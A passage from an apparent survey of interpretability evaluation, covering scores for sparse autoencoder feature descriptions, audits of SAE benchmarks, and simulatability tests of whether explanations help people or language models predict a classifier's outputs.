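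The table compares the broad description with an accurate one, assuming that 28 of the 30 continuations with praise are about acting and that none are about acting when the activation is zero.

| Measure | "Praise" | "Praise for acting" |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Responsiveness | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Purity | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Faithfulness | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Only the clarity score makes the fault obvious. The faithfulness score does not show it, because praise for acting is also praise. In practice, Puri and colleagues would not have calculated a faithfulness score for "praise", because they ran that resource-intensive test only on descriptions that scored at least 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness.

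The two middle scores depend on how common the broad concept is. If 100 of the 450 other texts had contained praise, responsiveness would have been 0.33 and purity 0.53. This may be why "belt" kept high scores on both measures in the paper, while another overly broad description scored low on both. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semantic Regexes* that overly narrow descriptions show the reverse pattern. "Praise for lead actresses" would have high clarity, since every text written from it activates the feature, but it would lose points for each strongly activating review of a male actor.

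A single score can mislead. In an older measure called simulation, a language model uses the description to guess how strongly the feature activates on each word, and the score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Puri and colleagues found that, among the 10% of Llama neuron descriptions with the highest simulation scores, clarity and responsiveness were barely above average and purity was below average.

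Scores also varied by type of feature. In Gemma-2, descriptions of neurons had higher clarity than descriptions of SAE features (0.67 against 0.57) but lower purity (0.61 against 0.69). Faithfulness was 0.01 for neurons and 0.16 for SAE features, so changing a single neuron almost never made the model write about the concept described.

### What activates a feature and what the feature does

The sentences that activate a feature do not necessarily reveal its effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., ACL 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates on sentences about business competition and makes words about war more likely. Seeing that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" requires both facts.

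Two proposed methods describe how a feature affects a model's output. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns activations into word scores, to list the words the feature makes more likely. The second amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 random texts and lists the words whose scores change most. A language model then turns either list into a description. Both methods take much less computation than searching millions of sentences.

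Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran two tests on descriptions of about 12,000 features from four models. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, a judge saw three sets of texts, each written while a different feature was amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

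Descriptions based on activating texts usually scored higher on the input test, and those based on outputs scored higher on the output test, by as much as 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. The exception was a set of Llama neurons, for which a more elaborate method based on activating texts scored higher on the input test.

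The FADE results show the same pattern. Descriptions consisting of the ten words a feature most favours had higher faithfulness than descriptions written from activating sentences (0.29 against 0.21), but lower clarity (0.38 against 0.57). The comparison is not quite fair, because a list of ten words is harder to write from than a phrase, and because the 0.5 threshold means the two faithfulness averages may cover different features.

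The choice between input-based and output-based descriptions often makes little difference. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two by hand for 100 features where both had passed the tests. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases, covered complementary aspects in 23%, and had no clear relation in 13%. In the other 23%, the output-based description was more general. Output-based descriptions matter more for steering a model. They can also help find prompts that activate "dead" features, which no text in the dataset activates. Prompts based on the descriptions and the words a feature makes more likely activated 62% of the dead features sampled from the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% of those from its MLP layers, which contain the neurons.

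### An audit of sparse autoencoder benchmarks

A description can also be poor because the SAE found a poor feature. Developers compare SAEs with SAEBench, a suite that includes a score for descriptions. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a paper from outside the ACL venues, audited six of its measures in three ways:

1. Rerun each measure five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The score should hardly change.
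2. Train several SAEs and score them at intervals. Scores should rise with training and separate better SAEs from worse ones.
3. Train 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. Scores should follow how well each SAE recovered those directions.

Chanin also shuffled the decoder of a real SAE, so that each feature kept its activating texts but received another feature's direction. The table shows the variation between reruns (standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) and the effect of shuffling.

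| Measure | What it tests | Variation | Score before → after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | Whether a few features predict attributes of a text, on 113 datasets | 0.2% | 0.881 → 0.881 |
| Sparse probing | The same, on 5 datasets | 0.3% | 0.858 → 0.857 |
| Description score | Whether a language model can predict from descriptions which texts activate a feature | 0.5% | 0.790 → 0.790 |
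| RAVEL | Whether an edit can change one attribute, such as a city's country, and leave others alone | 0.2% | 0.697 → 0.290 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing features stops a classifier from using an irrelevant cue, such as gender | 4.4% | 0.208 → −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing features harms the prediction of one class but not others | 39% | 0.046 → 0.004 |

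Chanin advises against using targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. With 500 features removed at a time, scores on both measures fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. On the artificial data at the standard setting, targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.03), and spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Sparse probing did better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on the relevant tasks. The most reliable measure overall was sae-probes, but even it did not reliably distinguish SAEs that differed in one setting.

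The description score is repeatable, but Chanin could not check it on the artificial data because the directions in that data have no meaning to describe. Shuffling gave the features entirely different effects on the model but did not change the score, which shows that the score tests only the input side. An SAE with random weights still reached 0.694, so a score of 0.790 is less impressive than it looks.

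### Scores for individual features

Description scores can be stable when averaged over many features even if the scores for individual features are not. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) recalculated four description scores, including purity, after changing the texts, the sample of activating examples, the describing model or the wording. The choice of examples alone accounted for 67% of the variation in purity on one model and 62% on another. For purity and two of the other scores, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as expected by chance. A developer who keeps only the best-described features from a single run is therefore choosing largely at random.

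The test items can also reveal the answer. In a common test called fuzzing, a language model decides whether the marked words in a text fit the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that one widely used site crops activating texts so that the strongest activation is usually in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle word is marked was 97.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for language models that read the description. Chen had to reconstruct the marks, and found no sign that the language models used this shortcut in the few cases that could reveal it. Still, a high score on such items is weak evidence for a description. Chen's remedy includes repeating the test with descriptions swapped between features. On simulation items without the shortcut, real descriptions scored 0.331 and swapped ones 0.013.

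### Whether anyone can use the description

Parkhamchuk and Payne reviewed 50 automatic descriptions by hand and rejected 19 for being too broad, too narrow, wrong, or unreadable, or for omitting the feature's effect on the output. They then had interpretability researchers write careful descriptions of 27 features. A language model was 58% accurate at predicting which texts activate a feature when given the researchers' descriptions, and 85% accurate when given the automatic ones. For one feature, the automatic description "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while a researcher's version that added "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the researchers' versions better, but they did not test whether either kind helped readers with any task.

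Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts descriptions of 12 features, some in ordinary English and some in a compact notation for word patterns. From each description, participants wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that should not. They did at least as well with the notation as with English on 9 of the 12 features. One feature required a time followed by "p.m.", and a participant who read the English description wrote about the evening without including "p.m.". The experiment measured how well people understood the descriptions, but not whether they could use them to improve a model.

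A well-described feature may not be the best means of controlling a model's output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites a benchmark on making a model answer in a chosen language. A direction calculated directly from the model's activations scored 84.5, and one built from SAE features scored 42.3, although the two methods used different layers.

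The developer trying to find faults in the film-review classifier cannot tell from an accurate label such as "praise for acting" whether that feature caused a particular wrong answer, or whether switching it off would correct the answer. The FADE scores also do not show whether a set of such concepts would help someone predict the classifier's labels. To test usefulness directly, researchers could plant a fault in a classifier, give the descriptions to half of a group of developers, and compare how many in each half find the fault.

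## Testing whether explanations help a simulator predict the model

A reader who understands how the film-review classifier works should be able to predict its label for a new review. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, an ACL paper, turned this idea into an experiment in which people predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations:

1. The participant studies 16 examples, each with its correct label and the model's output.
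2. The participant predicts the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The participant returns to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. The participant predicts the outputs for the same new inputs again. These inputs never come with explanations.

The effect of the explanations is the participants' accuracy in step 4 minus their accuracy in step 2. The model is right on half of the test inputs and wrong on the other half, so a participant who always gives the correct label scores 50%. Participants must answer every item, because otherwise a method whose explanations apply to only a few inputs could look better than it is.

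The participants were 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics. They worked with film reviews and with records of people whose income the model classified as above or below $50,000. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns of results also include a variant in which participants saw the model's output for each input and predicted its output for an edited version of that input.

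| Method | What participants see | Film reviews | Income records | Procedure above only, both kinds of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Word or feature scores | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 |
| Anchor | A rule under which the output rarely changes | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 |
| Prototype | The most similar known example | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 |
| Decision boundary | Edits that lead to a different output | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 |
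| Composite | All four together | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 |

Only LIME on income records has an interval that excludes zero. The other intervals are wide enough to include a useful effect, so the study doesn't show that the other methods fail. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for part of any gain. Participants' higher ratings of explanations did not reliably go with correct predictions.

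### Why the test items have no explanations

Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed a test in which people predict a model's output from the input and an explanation of that output. This is trivial with many explanation methods. LIME, for example, displays an estimate of the model's probability, which a participant could just copy. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies in which people predicted the same outputs that the explanations described.

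Withholding the explanations removes this kind of label leakage but makes the test harder. Readers have to draw general conclusions from a few examples and remember them, which some of the students found difficult. An accurate explanation of one review may also be little help with the next. A low score can therefore mean the explanations were too specific, even if they were faithful.

The alternative is to show explanations of the test items and correct for leakage. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, did this for free-text explanations, with a small language model, T5, as the simulator. An explanation leaks if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone, without the input. For each item, the gain is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The leakage-adjusted score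 (LAS) is then:

LAS = (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for the others) / 2

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. With these, the simulator's accuracy rises from 70% (56 of 80) to 95% (76 of 80), a gain of 25 points. With the other 20, it falls from 60% (12 of 20) to 55% (11 of 20), a loss of 5 points. Overall accuracy rises by 19 points, but the LAS is 10 because it gives the two groups equal weight: (25 − 5) / 2 = 10.

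The adjustment can reverse the conclusion. On the sentence-pair task SNLI, the simulator predicted 93.7% of one model's outputs when given its explanations, but their LAS was −15.8 because the explanations that did not leak made the simulator less accurate. But LAS can depend heavily on a few explanations. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of the human-written explanations for this task leak, so half of the LAS for those explanations depends on the remaining 3%.

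Sun also trains a second model as the simulator and gives it highlighted words or phrases as explanations for the unseen test items. Highlights can leak labels too, as Hsia and colleagues showed with words typical of each label, so part of any measured gain may come from leakage.

### Replacing people with a language model

A language model costs less to use as a simulator than a person, but it may not respond to explanations as people do. To check T5, the LAS paper's first three authors acted as simulators for 600 items. Human and T5 results correlated at 0.53 on which explanations leaked, but at only 0.29 on how much an explanation helped with each item. Only 50 of the 159 explanations that helped T5 also helped the human simulators. The others often didn't help because people could already predict the output from the input.

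*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a published user study with seven newer language models in place of the participants. The original study compared two kinds of explanation for an app's decisions about whether a driver was over the alcohol limit and whether a chemical was safe. The best models reproduced 6 of its 9 statistical results. They did best at predicting the app's output and worst at reporting confidence. This is weak evidence for using language models in prediction tests, because it comes from one study of two similar kinds of explanation, and the models may have seen that study in training.

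### How ConSim works

Poché and colleagues built on this evidence in ConSim, an ACL 2025 framework for testing concept-based explanations. A language model acts as the simulator and goes through three phases:

1. In the initial phase, it receives a description of the task. It may also receive a global explanation, which lists the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. In the learning phase, it may receive 20 texts with the classifier's outputs. Each text may come with a local explanation of the concepts that mattered for that output.
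3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts without any explanations of them.

For the film reviews, a global explanation might give "excellent, superb, wonderful" as the name of one concept and "++" as its importance for the label "positive". ConSim uses four signs, from "−−" to "++", because the simulators handled them better than numbers.

The score is the simulator's accuracy:

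accuracy = number of test texts where the simulator's guess equals the classifier's output / number of test texts

The formula doesn't use the correct label. If the classifier labels "The acting is dreadful" positive, the simulator has to answer "positive" as well. Half of the 40 texts in each run are ones the classifier gets wrong.

An accuracy of 0.65 means little without knowing what the simulator would have scored anyway, so each prompt with explanations has a matching baseline.

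| Explanations in the prompt | Other contents | Baseline without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Task description | Task description |
| Global | Task description, 20 texts with outputs | Task description, 20 texts with outputs |
| Global and local | Task description, 20 texts with outputs | Task description, 20 texts with outputs |

A second version of every prompt replaces the class names with neutral ones such as "Class_0". This is meant to prevent the simulator from ignoring the explanations and classifying the texts itself.

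### Ranking the methods by votes

Accuracies from different datasets are not comparable, because guessing among ten occupations is harder than guessing between positive and negative. Poché and colleagues therefore treat each experimental setting as a voter who ranks the methods by accuracy, and combine the votes by Copeland's method, a voting system based on pairwise contests:

win rate of A over B = (settings where A scores higher + 0.5 × ties) / all settings

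If method A beats the no-explanation baseline in two settings, ties in one and loses in one, its win rate is 2.5 / 4 = 62.5%, so A wins that contest. A method's final rank is 1 plus the number of contests it loses. Copeland's method ignores the size of each win, so a method can rank first by beating the others often but narrowly.

The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini to simulate five models (DistilBERT, T5, a modified version of each, and Llama-3-8B) on four datasets (occupations in short biographies, two sets of film reviews, and emotions in tweets). Combining these with the different methods, prompts and samples produced 24,560 settings according to the main text, but 23,360 according to an appendix. The whole set cost about $7, less than half of what Hase and Bansal paid one student for an hour.

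The concept methods differ in how they find directions in a model's activations. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which builds activations only by adding parts together, ranked first. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and independent component analysis (ICA) tied for second. Treating single neurons as concepts came fourth, and giving no explanation came fifth. Principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD), which capture as much variation as possible in few directions, came last, so their explanations were apparently worse than none. NMF only works on activations without negative values, so the experiment included modified models.

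The ranking was similar with Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro as simulators. Naming a concept by its five most activating words also worked better than choosing a label that OpenAI's o1 proposed. The ranking agreed only partly with scores for faithfulness and simplicity.

Explanations clearly raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy when the class names were hidden, but made no clear difference when the real names were visible. Poché and colleagues suspected that the simulator was solving the classification task itself instead of using the concepts.

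### Solving the task instead of predicting the model

Poché then led a larger replication, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026). It used six datasets, with one classifier for each, and four simulators: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. It also added attributions and free-text explanations. With Qwen as the simulator, the broad ranking of concept methods held. SAEs, ICA and a variant of NMF again beat the no-explanation baseline, with PCA and SVD near the bottom.

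However, the gains were small when class names were visible. For three of the simulators, concepts generally raised accuracy by one to three percentage points. Attributions produced a significant gain only with Qwen, and free-text explanations produced none. Llama did worse with every kind of explanation, and the drop was significant in four of five comparisons. The result for free-text explanations is less favourable than that of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which reports that self-explanations help predict a model's behaviour.

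The simulators hardly needed explanations to score well. On several datasets they scored above 0.7 from the task description and class names alone, without having seen a single output of the classifier. Because half the test texts are ones that the classifier gets wrong, the score can be written as:

score = (share of right outputs matched + share of wrong outputs matched) / 2

A simulator that labels every text correctly matches all of the model's right outputs and none of its wrong ones, so it scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. To score 0.7, a simulator that matches every right output must also match 40% of the wrong ones, since (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7. If it matches 90% of the right outputs, it must match 50% of the wrong ones.

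The simulator matched 40% of the classifier's errors without any knowledge of the classifier, probably because the same texts are difficult for both models. A sarcastic review could mislead both, for example, or the dataset's "correct" label may be doubtful and both models may output the same alternative. A score well above 0.5 is therefore not evidence that the simulator has learned anything from the explanations.

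Poché and colleagues propose that the simulators' predictions depend mostly on what they already know about the task, and that explanations change them only slightly. Several results fit this hypothesis:

- For any two prompts, with or without explanations, the simulators gave the same answer to 77% to 90% of the texts on average.
- On IMDB film reviews, all four simulators gave the correct label more than 90% of the time when they had no examples. They matched the classifier on only about half the texts, as expected from a simulator that just labels reviews correctly.
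- For a classifier that distinguishes dentists, physicians and surgeons, the SAE explanation linked "dentist" to words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". The SVD explanation said only that words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" counted against it. Both methods averaged 0.712.
- Gains were clearest for emotions that are easily confused, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did worse without explanations.

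Telling the simulator explicitly to reproduce the classifier's outputs, even where it disagreed with them, did not help. It generally lowered the scores.

### How hidden class names let explanations leak

Hiding the class names may not block this shortcut, because the explanations can reveal which class is which. Without explanations, a simulator that recognises a biography as a surgeon's doesn't know whether to answer "Class_0" or "Class_1". But if the explanations show that "D.D.S." and "teeth" count towards Class_0, the simulator can infer that Class_0 is "dentist" and go back to classifying the biographies itself.

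The key, which shows which name belongs to which class, helps even a simulator that knows nothing about the classifier. With three hidden classes, guessing gives an expected score of 0.33, while a simulator that has the key and labels every text correctly scores 0.5.

Poché and colleagues measured the problem with a deliberately empty explanation called classes-as-concepts, in which each concept is the name of a class. When the class names are visible, the explanation lists the concept "surgeon" as counting towards the class "surgeon", which is uninformative. Its average score in this setting was within 0.002 of the score without explanations. When the class names are hidden, it lists "surgeon" as counting towards Class_0, and it scored higher than every real concept method.

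With Qwen as the simulator, its average lead under hidden names was 0.138 over no explanation and 0.022 over the best real method, an SAE, so the SAE gained about 0.116 over no explanation. An explanation that only translated the class names would have gained more, so the SAE's gain need not reflect any information about how the classifier works. Removing class names from the explanations would not solve this, because "teeth" reveals the class about as well as "dentist" does.

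### What the replication refutes

The replication removes the main support for the claim that ConSim's gains under hidden names show that the explanations are useful, because those gains could come largely or entirely from leaked labels. The replication also shows that high accuracy alone doesn't measure an explanation's usefulness.

Leaked class names can't explain the small gains with visible names, because classes-as-concepts had no advantage in that setting. SAEs also beat each of the five other concept methods in 60% to 66% of the matched comparisons, by an average of 0.013 to 0.018. The ranking therefore reflects some real difference, but it is too small to matter much to a developer choosing a method.

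The explanations may have contained little information about the classifier, or the simulators may have failed to use what was there, so the replication does not show that the explanations were useless either. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) help to separate these possibilities with *ALMANACS*, a benchmark from outside the ACL venues. They asked two small language models yes-or-no questions with no objective answer, on topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions, so a simulator could not succeed just by knowing the right answer. GPT-4 then predicted each model's probability of answering "yes" after reading ten similar questions with their answers and explanations. They measured the error with KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction.

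None of the four kinds of explanation reliably helped. GPT-4's average error for one model was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 to 0.10 with them. For the other model, it was 0.08 without explanations and 0.08 to 0.10 with them. Mills and colleagues then replaced the language model with a simple formula and wrote explanations they knew were informative. GPT-4's error fell from 0.54 to 0.30 with a vague description of the formula, and to 0.16 with its exact weights. GPT-4 could evidently use good explanations, at least of a simple formula, which suggests that the explanations of the language models contained little useful information for prediction.

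Ten people answered a sample of the questions in GPT-4's place, and the explanations gave them no clear overall benefit either. But on the hiring questions, free-text explanations and word scores helped the people and not GPT-4. A test that uses a language model as the simulator can therefore miss a benefit that people would get.

The replication has no human participants, so it does not affect Hase and Bansal's results. But people can also take the first shortcut. Before seeing any explanations, the students already predicted about 63% of outputs on film reviews, whereas always giving the correct label would have scored 50%. Subtracting this starting accuracy is therefore as important for people as for language models.

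### Running the test on a new classifier

Poché and colleagues make five recommendations for automated tests, which an evaluator can apply in this order:

1. Choose a task that the simulator can't easily solve from general knowledge, because it is new or because its classes are hard to tell apart. Ordinary film reviews are a poor choice.
2. Include more of the classifier's errors than would occur naturally. If 80% of the test texts are errors, a simulator that labels everything correctly scores only 0.2. With just two classes, though, a simulator that noticed the pattern could score 0.8 by reversing every label, so this step works better with three or more.
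3. Add an explanation that does nothing but leak the label, such as classes-as-concepts. A method that can't beat it under hidden names has not shown that it conveys anything about the classifier.
4. Use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report their results separately. An average over the four in the replication would have hidden Llama's losses.
5. Repeat the test on enough random samples of texts, and report the size of each gain as well as its statistical significance. The replication used 50 samples per setting, because a single run of 20 test texts can change the score only in steps of 0.05.

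The simulators in the replication had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without writing out any reasoning first. Poché and colleagues caution that larger models might behave differently. A stronger simulator could make better use of an explanation, as GPT-4 did with the simple formula. It would also be better at the classification task itself, so researchers would need a harder task to measure how much the explanations help.

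## Predicting the model on altered inputs

Suppose the film-review classifier labels a review positive and explains that the review praises the acting. A reader who believes this explanation can predict its labels for other reviews that mention the acting. If those predictions fail, the explanation was misleading, however sensible it sounded. Researchers use the term "counterfactual simulatability" for how well the explanation of one answer lets an observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

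Altered inputs can distinguish between two explanations for the same answer. "Praise for the acting" and "praise for the photography" could each explain why a model labels a film review "positive", but they imply different labels for a review that praises the photography and criticizes the acting.

### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to apply this test to free-text explanations. The paper appeared in 2024 at ICML, a machine learning conference outside the ACL venues. The procedure has four steps:

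1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write six to ten related questions to which the explanation should apply.
3. People decide whether the explanation implies an answer to each one. They may fill gaps with common knowledge, but they must follow the explanation wherever it is relevant. The evaluator drops questions with no implied answer.
4. The model answers the remaining questions.

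Two scores follow:

precision = remaining questions where the model gives the implied answer / all remaining questions

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of remaining questions

In an invented example, the classifier's explanation is "Praise for the acting outweighs complaints about the plot".

| Altered review | Implied label | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|
| "The plot is dull, but the acting is wonderful" | positive | positive |
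| "The acting is brilliant, but the plot is absurd" | positive | negative |
| "The story is thin, but the cast is excellent" | positive | positive |
| "The music is lovely" | none | not needed |

Precision is 2/3, or 0.67. One way to measure the similarity of two reviews is to divide the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring words like "the" and "but". The first two reviews share two of six words, "plot" and "acting", so their similarity is 0.33. The other two pairs share no words. The average similarity is 0.11, so generality is 1 − 0.11, or 0.89.

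That figure overstates generality. The three reviews make almost the same point, so a similarity measure based on meaning would give a lower score. Chen and colleagues' own questions scored 0.66 for generality when similarity was measured by shared words and 0.30 when it was measured by meaning, so generality scores are comparable only when they use the same measure.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was between 77% and 84%. In one failure, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered "yes" and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no".

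A reader would have seen nothing wrong with that explanation. Across the dataset, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.02 between an explanation's precision and people's ratings of its plausibility. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.38, so noisy ratings don't account for the result. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not improve their precision.

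As a check that the test can detect bad explanations, the model was made to justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. This is an easy case, since such an explanation supports an answer the model did not give. A harder check would use a false reason for the answer it chose.

The precision scores also lack a baseline without explanations, so they include questions like "Can sparrows fly?", which almost anyone could predict.

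### Summaries and medical advice

Observers can't predict the exact wording of a summary as they can a yes-or-no answer, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, INLG 2025) asks them to predict only pieces of content. GPT-4 Turbo splits the explanation into short units, such as "the key event" and "a quotation". An altered article counts only if it contains every unit. Precision is the share of units that appear in the model's summary of the altered article. If that article reports a ceremony and quotes an athlete, but the summary mentions only the ceremony, precision is 0.5.

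Testing medical advice takes an extra step because the advice rarely repeats the symptoms. GPT-4 Turbo sorts the units into patient details, which the altered question must contain, and suggestions, which the new advice should repeat.

Student annotators judged GPT-4 Turbo's explanations on news articles and on questions that patients had sent to a Taiwanese health website.

| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
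|---|---|---|---|
| News summary | Chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summary | Written after the output | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Chain of thought | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | Written after the output | 0.26 | 0.59 |

A larger automatic evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 produced similar results, with precision between 0.66 and 0.93 for summaries and between 0.46 and 0.66 for medical advice. For all three models, chains of thought were more precise than explanations written afterwards on summaries, but less precise on medical advice.

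Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that summarizing is a skill a model applies in much the same way to every article, while medical advice depends on knowledge and can change with one detail. In their example, a user sometimes has chest pain during exercise, and a model might recommend warming up and exercising less intensely. If the user adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking it.

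The new advice in this example is sensible, and the explanation of the first answer may have been accurate. The explanation still scores lower because the test requires the old suggestions to reappear whenever the old symptoms do. Low precision on medical advice is therefore partly a result of how the test treats added information. GPT-4 Turbo was also less reliable at preparing the medical tests. It split 96% of the summary explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones, and only 52 of its 90 altered medical questions contained all the required details, compared with 74 of 76 altered articles.

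The good scores for summaries also deserve less weight. The prompt required abstract explanations that did not reveal the article's topic, which raises generality. Almost any competent summary mentions the key event, so an observer could predict that a model's summary would mention it without knowing anything about the model.

### How the choice of question changes the benefit

Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth released two preprints in 2026 that measure the missing baseline. In the first, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, a simulator predicts the model's answer to an altered StrategyQA question both with and without the explanation of the original answer.

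They altered each question in seven ways. Three language models wrote one version each. The other four versions followed fixed recipes:

- replace a key term with a related one ("a car" becomes "a sports car")
- change a quantity ("Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?")
- add background facts
- reverse an assumption ("If there were no king of France but a president instead...")

When language models acted as simulators, explanations always improved their predictions on average, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker simulator and about 15 for a stronger one. The weaker simulator's largest gains were mostly on questions with a replaced term or a reversed assumption, while questions with changed quantities were among those where the stronger one gained most. The stronger simulator had little to gain on questions with added background facts, because it already predicted 63% of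 those answers without an explanation, compared with 41% for the weaker one.

An accuracy of 41% on yes-or-no questions is below chance. Apparently, the simulators could decline to guess, and refusals counted as errors. If so, part of the gain came from simulators guessing more often once they had an explanation, whether or not it contained any useful information about the model.

The 28 human participants had to guess every time, and they gained far less. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a net improvement of 14 predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose most, by 6 points, on questions that added background facts. On questions that reversed an assumption, it rose from 36% to 40%.

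Participants' notes show how an explanation can raise confidence without improving accuracy. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. The language model simulator matched people's individual predictions only about 60% of the time, so its large gains are weak evidence of how much people would gain.

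### Highlighted sentences and self-generated reasons

The second preprint, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compares different kinds of explanation on the same test. In SQuAD 2.0, a model answers questions about a passage or reports that the passage has no answer. The paper uses 1,204 pairs of these questions, each pair about a single passage. GPT-5-mini predicts the model's answer to the second question, with or without an explanation of the model's answer to the first.

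To compare feature attributions fairly with written reasons, they turned the attributions into text, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the highest-scoring sentences. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
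| The sentence and its most influential word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Reason written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Single words did not help the simulator, and rewriting the attributions as fluent text removed most of their benefit. Adding the most influential word to the sentence also reduced the gain, even though the simulator lost no information. The result depends on both the explanation's content and how the simulator responds to its format.

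Chains of thought did best by a wide margin, whereas the first preprint and Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between chains of thought and reasons written afterwards. The passages may explain why the results differ. For example, GPT-5-mini first predicted that the model would give 1890 as the founding date of an Office of Eastern Medicine. The chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and GPT-5-mini switched to the correct prediction, that the model would give no answer. Because this fact is about the passage, it would have helped GPT-5-mini predict the answer of any careful model.

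### Normalized Simulatability Gain

A gain of 5 points means more when the simulator started at 90% than when it started at 50%. Mayne and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICML in 2026, correct for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 32B, explanations raised the simulators' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, a gain of 10.2 points out of a possible 28.8. The Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is this fraction, about 35%. An NSG of 100% would mean that the simulators predicted every case correctly with the explanations, and a negative NSG would mean that the explanations lowered their accuracy.

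The altered questions come from real records instead of a language model. Mayne and colleagues used seven datasets, on subjects such as heart patients, employees and moral dilemmas, and paired cases that differ in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. This keeps the alterations realistic and avoids questions that test the model's knowledge instead of how it makes decisions. For example, if a model gives the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to explain why the hummingbird is heavier, an observer still can't predict whether it would say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill.

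The study tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Five language models, four of them also among the 18, acted as simulators. Every model's explanations helped the simulators on average, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. The smallest models scored lowest, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not consistently score higher.

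A simulator cannot score perfectly when the model it predicts answers partly at random. For Qwen 3 32B, always predicting the model's most frequent answer would give an NSG of 78%, so randomness explains some of the shortfall from a perfect score, but not most of it.

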